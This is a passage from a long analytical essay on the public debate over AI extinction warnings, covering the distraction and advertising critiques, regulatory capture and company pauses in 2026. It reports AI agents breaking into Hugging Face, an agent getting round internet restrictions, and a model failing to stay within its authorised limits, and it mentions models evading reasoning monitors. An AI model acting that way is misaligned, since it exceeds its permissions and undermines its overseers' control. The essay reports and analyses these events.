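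The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it persisted after the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the stories only in the last 1 per cent of the main training achieved most of the benefit. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

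These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run of each. A model that picks the right answer may still act differently when it has tools and a long task. But if the results hold for larger models, developers can fix most of the problem by adding text, and nobody has to stop writing about the danger. Many of the good stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so their writers need to know what the harmful actions are. However, Tice and colleagues think developers may need to filter out technical detail about how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model evade that monitoring.

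### Sober language and its record

Abrams wants the heads of AI companies to be open about risks but to keep the story "based on facts and not fear", and offers as a model Dario Amodei, who called early in 2026 for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. The advice is sensible but hard to apply. One of Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language is Altman telling the Senate that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Altman could hardly have put this more mildly and still given a warning. A sober speaker can also give a frightening estimate, as Amodei did only months before his call for sober discussion, when he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent.

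Advocates of blunt warnings reply that people have already tried measured language and been ignored. In November 2023, at Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The first Safety Report came out fifteen months later, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which its hosts had named the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

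The reply shows that careful wording was not enough, but it doesn't show that blunt wording works better. No leading laboratory paused after the blunt open letter of March 2023 either. Governments perhaps responded fastest to the extinction statement of May 2023, which was blunt about the worst outcome but gave no probability.

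## The case that talk of extinction distracts and advertises

Some critics object to the careful warnings as much as to the blunt ones, because they think extinction is the wrong subject. Most of them want strict rules about what AI does now, and they think talk of extinction makes those rules harder to get.

The best-known version of this view is an editorial that *Nature* published in June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, and that Huw Price later answered. The editorial argued that the threat of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its central passage.

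Critics who hold this view make one or more of three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that talk of extinction takes limited attention and money away from work on bias, surveillance, labour and misinformation. The second is that a company advertises its power to investors when it says its product could end the world. The third is that journalists treat the people who build AI as the only experts on it.

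### Where the critics disagree

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and sociologist Alex Hanna list harms that include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They think the idea of machines going rogue is a fantasy. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and say people read meaning into the output.

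Gary Marcus shares their concern about present harms but expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, thinks AI may lead to revolutionary products and sees no reason why building them should endanger anyone. Bender doubts that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says companies use the word to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

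They also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. Bender and Hanna call the companies' statements posturing. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. So does Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and thought Coxon's posts were valuable evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe.

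The part of the case that relies on AI being feeble has held up worst. Bender and Hanna's article appeared in print in February 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the effect on the company was the same whether or not the agents understood what they were doing. AI agents therefore already attack strangers' computers, although that is still a long way from causing extinction.

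Ball reasonably replies that people who say the agents had "gone rogue" let OpenAI off too lightly. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off at any time if anyone had been watching. But many people who warn about extinction would agree with her. Coxon blamed two companies by name, and he fears exactly this kind of carelessness.

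### Has extinction taken attention from other harms?

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They added that the two kinds of risk are connected. If apps designed to be addictive worsen a mental health crisis, for example, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise saw no reason why doomsday risks should stop people from talking about present harms.

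People can work on both extinction and bias, but they may not do so in practice, because a minister has limited time and a newspaper has only one front page. Still, talk of extinction harms work on bias only if it takes time or money from that work in particular, rather than from unrelated subjects such as farm policy or football, and takes more than it brings in by making people interested in AI. Whether it does is a factual question that most people on both sides have answered without checking the evidence.

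Late in 2023 an AI governance analyst, who sympathised more with the people worried about extinction, looked at the funding and found evidence against the distraction claim. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after widespread press coverage of extinction risk that spring, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The foundation's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

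Critics of the extinction warnings kept their audience too. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time the warnings were in the news.

The analyst also estimated how Google searches about extinction affected searches on other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other subjects showed no clear effect. The estimate is valid only if nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. That is doubtful, because a news report that quotes both Geoffrey Hinton and Bender would send readers to look up both. Such reports would make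 both kinds of search rise together, which could hide a real distraction.

A bigger difficulty is that the distraction claim depends on what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nearly everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT, and the Algorithmic Justice League might otherwise have grown even faster. This seems unlikely for funding, at least, because the two causes mostly have different funders. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on extinction from AI, would more likely have spent the money on malaria or farm animals than on biased software.

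The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is stronger where the agenda has a fixed length. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects close to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers reasonably argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms, but this still left those harms with a quarter of the roundtables on risks.

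Policymakers have, if anything, done more about present harms than about possible catastrophes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the bill best known for addressing AI catastrophes, but in the preceding month he had signed 17 other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

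When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended both its protections against bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. This suggests that supporters of either kind of rule have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

The warnings of September 2026 brought extinction back into the headlines. Some weeks later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction, cited polling from David Shor in which 80 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. The fear of job losses was still more common, but without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether one fear had grown at the other's expense. Mowshowitz also quotes an observer at a Senate hearing on rogue agents who said that every senator present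 wanted much harsher liability for AI developers. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a law could also help someone the police arrest because of a faulty face match.

Evidence about the press is thinner. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. All of them thought that stories about AI ran to unhelpful extremes, with AI either solving everything or taking over, and they said stories about everyday uses, such as caring for the elderly, were missing. These are opinions of the coverage, and nobody counted the articles, but they do show that the complaint is older than the warnings of 2023.

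Society as a whole, then, shows little sign of distraction so far, though a summit or a hearing can be lopsided. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes individuals less concerned about bias.

### Is it advertising?

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, compared it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers existed. He calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe what they say, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

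*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had made a similar demand the day after the extinction statement. It argued that if the company heads who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility. Suppose a careful company's work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12 to 10 per cent. Its head can believe in a 10 per cent risk and still be right to carry on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced it. But if the company mainly speeds up its rivals, and raises the chance from 8 to 10 per cent, Newport is right that it should stop. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at two of the laboratories,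 leans towards Newport's view. He says the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

A different objection, from a reader of Newport's essay, was that oil companies in the 1970s knew their product was dangerous and carried on regardless. People can sincerely believe in a danger and still put profit first, so a company that hasn't stopped isn't necessarily bluffing. But another reader noted that the oil companies hid what they knew. Newport wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their products and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. If they do believe in the danger, following his advice would make them act more like the oil companies.

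#### What the staff say

Mowshowitz thinks the AI labs' conduct refutes the charge that talk of extinction is advertising. He argues that if the labs wanted the public to hear about extinction, they would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and the most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to talk. He says the discouragement comes mostly from workplace culture and sometimes from staff being refused permission to speak, particularly at Anthropic. He also reports the recent resignation of Robert O'Callahan, who had worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper and thought AI was already moving too fast.

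Some of his evidence comes from video interviews released in autumn 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has so far published 12 of the interviews. Of those 12 people, only Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's founder, had worked at Anthropic. This fits Mowshowitz's account, but Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. Hubinger fits the account less well, since he gave his figure publicly while still employed at Anthropic.

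The interviews and resignations are good evidence that the staff are not advertising, since a researcher who gives up a salary to demand a ban is unlikely to be promoting the technology. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that whistleblowers can benefit personally, such as through book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't make their warnings wrong.

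The charge of advertising is harder to dismiss for company heads. A company might well want the public to hear that its technology is immensely powerful and that it is the careful one, while discouraging employees from saying that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says, because the laboratory pays her. Her advice is honest, but viewers can't tell from it whether she is more likely to overstate or understate the risk, since her employer might gain from either alarm or reassurance.

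#### Do warnings raise valuations?

Marcus claims that every time people shout that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more. He gives no figures, and good ones would be hard to find. The usual test is to see how a company's share price moves on the day of a warning, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet sold shares to the public.

Comparing companies' valuations shows little about whether talk of extinction attracts investors. Safe Superintelligence, which a founder of OpenAI started in 2024 with the stated aim of building superintelligence safely, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 without a product, which seems to support Marcus. But Thinking Machines, a start-up by another former OpenAI executive who said little about extinction, reached $12 billion three months later before releasing anything. Investors were probably paying for the founders' reputations in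 both cases. Nvidia, whose head Jensen Huang has repeatedly criticised the warnings, became the first company worth $5 trillion.

By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were also plainly causing both laboratories trouble, which weakens the case that they are advertising. Big Technology notes that the warnings had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the laboratories needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. Kokal, in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, reports that OpenAI was delaying its plans for a public listing, but does not say that the warnings were the reason.

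The charge is more plausible for earlier years, when few investors believed that machines could become so powerful and fear of them helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Ball suggests that alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship", whatever the speaker intends. But a warning that sells shares can still be correct, and investors have to look at the arguments to find out whether it is.

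### Who counts as an expert?

Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* in 2023 that tech leaders who write open letters are drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert. Philip Ball made the same complaint in *Prospect* in October 2026. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Reporters hardly asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Bender told Ball that people in the industry are readily believed whether they promise paradise or disaster, while critics are put in a "sceptics box".

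Research on the British press supports the complaint. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford studied eight months of AI coverage in 2018, five years before the extinction statement. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative, and a third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Journalists were already deferring to the builders of AI when the news was mostly about products, so warnings of extinction can't have caused that deference. Ball himself gives an optimistic example, the forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says the people who develop drugs are much less impressed.

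One of Price and Connelly's rules for new dangers is to listen to the experts, especially when their message is unwelcome. Their example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers overruled him, and seven people died. Price and Connelly acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because Boisjoly and his fellow engineers had designed the system they expected to fail, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence.

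Boisjoly was also asked a narrower question, whether a rubber seal would hold in the cold, and answering it was his job. Judging the claim that AI will kill everyone takes expertise from several fields. Researchers at the laboratories are the best witnesses on how their models behave in tests and how their employers treat safety. But biologists, soldiers and the engineers who run power grids are the people to ask whether a hostile AI could get a plague made or shut down a country's electricity. Marcus complains that the people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work, and that he has never seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how superintelligence would lead to the death of every last human.

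Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees that most insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster will start. But it also criticises left-leaning sceptics for dismissing Coxon by reflex because doing so suited their existing view of the industry.

Asking more AI researchers is only a partial remedy. AI Impacts surveyed them again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Smartmania, 1,489 people answered, and they put the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. This shows that the worry extends well beyond a few companies with something to sell. But only about a tenth of those approached replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. The respondents also had much the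 same training as Coxon and Hubinger.

The same standard applies to the critics. A linguist can teach reporters a lot about why fluent text looks like thought, but that doesn't qualify her to say what a group of AI agents could do to a bank. Price and Connelly told *Nature* that its editors could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss the danger, and Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) noted that the editorial had dismissed it without engaging with the arguments.

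Marginal Revolution was less fair when it called the editorial's practical proposal "standard lameness". The editorial wanted the coming British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. A man whom police jailed because of a faulty face match knows things about how officials use AI that no laboratory researcher does, including how hard it is to persuade them that the machine is wrong. Anyone planning to rely on human supervisors to catch a dangerous system's mistakes would benefit from hearing from him.

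## The case that the warnings are fearmongering and a bid for control

Some investors and company heads distrust the warnings as much as Emily Bender does, but they want fewer rules on AI and faster development. Marc Andreessen set out their position in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a week after the extinction statement. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI start-ups. David Sacks, an investor who advised the Trump White House on AI, broadly agrees with him. So do Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Yann LeCun, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir.

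Critics of the warnings make four claims, though not every critic defends all four: predictions of extinction have no technical basis, delay means more deaths and less wealth, China will not slow down, and licensing burdens small firms most. They conclude that rules written out of fear would mainly help the companies that are already ahead.

### Is there a technical basis for the fear?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He also asks what observation would prove the believers wrong.

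A program doesn't need to be alive to defeat people, though. Chess programs beat players who are trying hard to stop them. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who published his notes on Andreessen's essay, points out that Andreessen begins by promising every child an infinitely compassionate tutor, then treats AI as mere code once danger comes up. Like Andreessen, Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen called his opponents names instead of arguing for that conclusion.

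LeCun has a better argument. He holds that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous machine would need. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence, so engineers could build intelligent machines whose objectives keep them under human control. Researchers can test both claims. However, the first applies only to language models and would not cover their successors, and the second shows that safe machines are possible, not that companies will build them.

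Sankar told Fox News in September 2026 that the prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality", according to Townhall (2026). He blamed effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, and called it a "doomsday cult" that had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s. Some people did form the fear long before they had any modern system to examine, so it is fair to ask what evidence they had. They also had no product to sell at the time, which counts against the theory that they made the danger up for profit.

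Sacks is more moderate. In May 2025 he said on the All-In podcast that widespread job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as suspecting an agenda.

### The costs of delay and the race with China

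In a second essay in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Dario Amodei accepts much of the premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He and Andreessen disagree about what a delay would achieve. Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary, so he sees only harm in any delay.

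Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race. He wants the United States to build AI as fast as it can, following what he presents as Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that Sacks told CBS News the Chinese would "race ahead" if Americans paused all development.

Beijing has given this view some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But the American and Chinese governments agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so China is at least willing to talk.

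Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China and would restrict its access to advanced chips. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a one-year halt could use up all of it. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a strong objection to a long American pause but a much weaker one to a short pause.

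### Who can afford to comply?

Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, makes the argument about small firms in most detail in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025). He says that a firm of five people lacks the lawyers and compliance staff that let large companies cope with almost any rule. American legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills by the time he wrote. He wants them to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction.

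His main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to rein in the big banks. Since then more than a thousand community banks have closed, and the biggest banks have grown. But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from about 14,000 in 1984 to about 6,500 in 2010, so the act can't have started the decline, though it may have sped it up.

Aviation offers a better precedent. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never let a new airline join the major carriers. McCune, however, praises the 1938 act that created the board, because it replaced a patchwork of rules that had held airlines back. Both have a point, since a single national regulator can help an industry grow while protecting the companies already in it from competition.

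In June 2025 Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. Huang has also said that constant talk of the end of the world discourages the investment that would make AI safer. He has an interest in the dispute, because Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China and Amodei has urged Washington to ban such sales.

### Baptists and bootleggers

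Andreessen explains the politics with a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was American laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Politicians can cite the Baptists' respectable reason in public while the bootleggers profit.

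Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe. His bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government licensed a few large AI firms and shut out start-ups and open models (which anyone can download and modify). He says the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. He also says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger.

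The model helps explain how a rule can pass for good reasons and still do harm, but it doesn't show that the danger is false. Andreessen concedes that bootleggers can exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. If being paid makes a person's opinion suspect, as his last addition implies, then his own opinion is suspect too, since he ends the essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers.

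Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. A libertarian, or a patient waiting for a cure, can sincerely campaign against AI rules alongside an investor who would profit from having none.

The model also depends on both groups wanting the same rule, and by late 2026 they often didn't. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei, the supposed bootlegger, rejected even a pause, which put him at odds with what many of the Baptists most wanted. Safety experts told Common Dreams (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, 2026) that his own plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

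### "Go ahead": Amodei and Sacks in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, before Jacob Coxon resigned, the New York State Assembly published a statement (2026) asking the leading laboratories to agree among themselves on how to pace development in a way outsiders could verify. Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He had also seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

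He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. By 2026 they could teach a great deal, so an extra year or two would be valuable. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
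2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Sam Altman agreed within a day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

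Sacks replied on X on 13 September, in a post that Townhall (2026) quotes at length. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, which he said they could do whenever they liked because they were the frontier and, by their own account, were pulling further ahead. He said they should stop pretending that they needed permission, that the government had to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, or that evaluators had to police rivals who weren't at the frontier. Slowing down would also be good business, he argued, because customers want reliable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous lawsuits. If they would slow down only in exchange for their preferred regulations, he said, everyone would know that they were seeking regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

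The next day he told CBS that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if Amodei thought AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or step aside.

Others asked before Sacks why the companies wanted Washington's help. When laboratory staff called in July for tools to slow AI down, critics objected that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records. It is a good question. Amodei's answer, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, is that regulation also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". If Anthropic slows down alone, another company will create much the same danger a little later.

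The strength of that answer depends partly on how far behind the rivals are. Sacks said they weren't at the frontier. But *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. If Google is right about the ranking, two companies slowing down would not have been enough for long.

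In the same post that accused the two companies of wanting a cartel, Sacks told them that the easiest course was to agree with each other not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law is also a real obstacle to such an agreement. American law is hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei therefore had reason to want the government involved. He didn't necessarily need new legislation, because companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement.

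Sacks's two arguments also conflict. If a slowdown by the leading American companies would let China catch up, that would be true whether the slowdown was voluntary or required by law.

Dave Karpf raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace, especially while it prepares to sell shares. A company in the lead loses little if everyone slows down together, and Amodei himself had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

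#### Lawsuits instead of licences

Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its defective products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe had already chosen this approach, with strict rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

Liability has an advantage over licensing because its cost depends on how much harm a product does, so a careful start-up may never pay anything. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* takes Amodei's silence about liability as a sign that he prefers rules his company can easily afford. However, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so liability gives owners too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

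The administration Sacks advised has also proposed to weaken liability. Its March 2026 framework for federal legislation would override many state AI laws and stop states from penalising developers for what other people unlawfully do with their products, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). Product liability in America is mostly state law, so a broadly worded version could block some of the lawsuits that Sacks expects to discipline the companies. The framework also contained no safety-testing or transparency requirements for the leading companies, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* pointed out.

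### Which companies backed which bills?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. If he was right, one would expect Anthropic to have supported rules that burden small rivals more than itself. The best-known state bills provide only limited evidence of this.

| Bill | Developers it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
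|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those training models at a cost above $100 million | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Critical |
| New York RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | In its final form, those above $500 million in annual revenue | Welcomed the final deal | Welcomed the final deal | Opposed |

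Illinois's SB 315 also covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These laws apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and exempt almost every start-up. Amodei made this point about SB 53 in reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is true of start-ups that build products on its models, but the few that train their own large models compete with it.

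McCune writes that California's SB 1047 would have banned open source models and that some versions would have affected hobbyists. The final bill contained no such ban, and its threshold was far beyond any hobbyist's budget, although developers of open models had reason to fear liability for what others did with them. Anthropic had asked legislators to drop the state agency that the bill would have created. A company that wanted a friendly regulator to shut out its competitors would more likely have asked them to keep it.

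Lawfare notes that revenue thresholds don't resolve the dispute, because start-ups deny that these exemptions protect them. Large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier, and a start-up that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one with $50 billion. The rule would exempt small firms and burden a medium-sized challenger most, just when it might begin to threaten the leaders.

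OpenAI's record fits the charge differently, because it looks more like a preference for rules that have not been written yet than an attempt to capture a regulator. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, while his company was lobbying in Brussels to soften the European Union's AI Act. The next year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

The charge is stronger against the proposals of 2026 than against these bills. Sacks said in August that Amodei and Demis Hassabis wanted a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in America. In November Amodei proposed a law under which the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies would gain much more by capturing an official who can block a release than one who only collects safety reports. Brivael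 Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

Both sides also pay for campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that would gain from looser rules, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two early investors in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have long funded organisations that warn about AI, so some of the campaigners do depend on people who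 would gain if Anthropic prospered. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* puts Moskovitz's spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion.

### The dropped pledge and the pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It removed the pledge that month, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

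Stopping alone achieves little when rivals are close behind, which is a respectable reason for the change. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise. The pledge was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when stopping would hurt it, and the company withdrew the pledge as that moment came nearer. Anyone who doubts a company's warnings can fairly cite the withdrawal.

The companies did slow down later in the year. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped some cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. By the end of the month it had also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1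 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

These measures cost money, but a company doesn't have to fear human extinction to withhold a product that disobeys its users. Sacks's explanation, that reliability is good business, accounts for most of the measures.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is harder to explain that way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law with five elements, from risk assessments to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of the training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14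 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable.

This is more or less what Sacks had told the company to do, and Anthropic did it without waiting for a law. But the delay came eleven weeks after his challenge, and the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. By then it had sold shares to the public, and they rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have hoped for protection from competition or just liked that the company seemed careful, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

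### What would a sincere company do?

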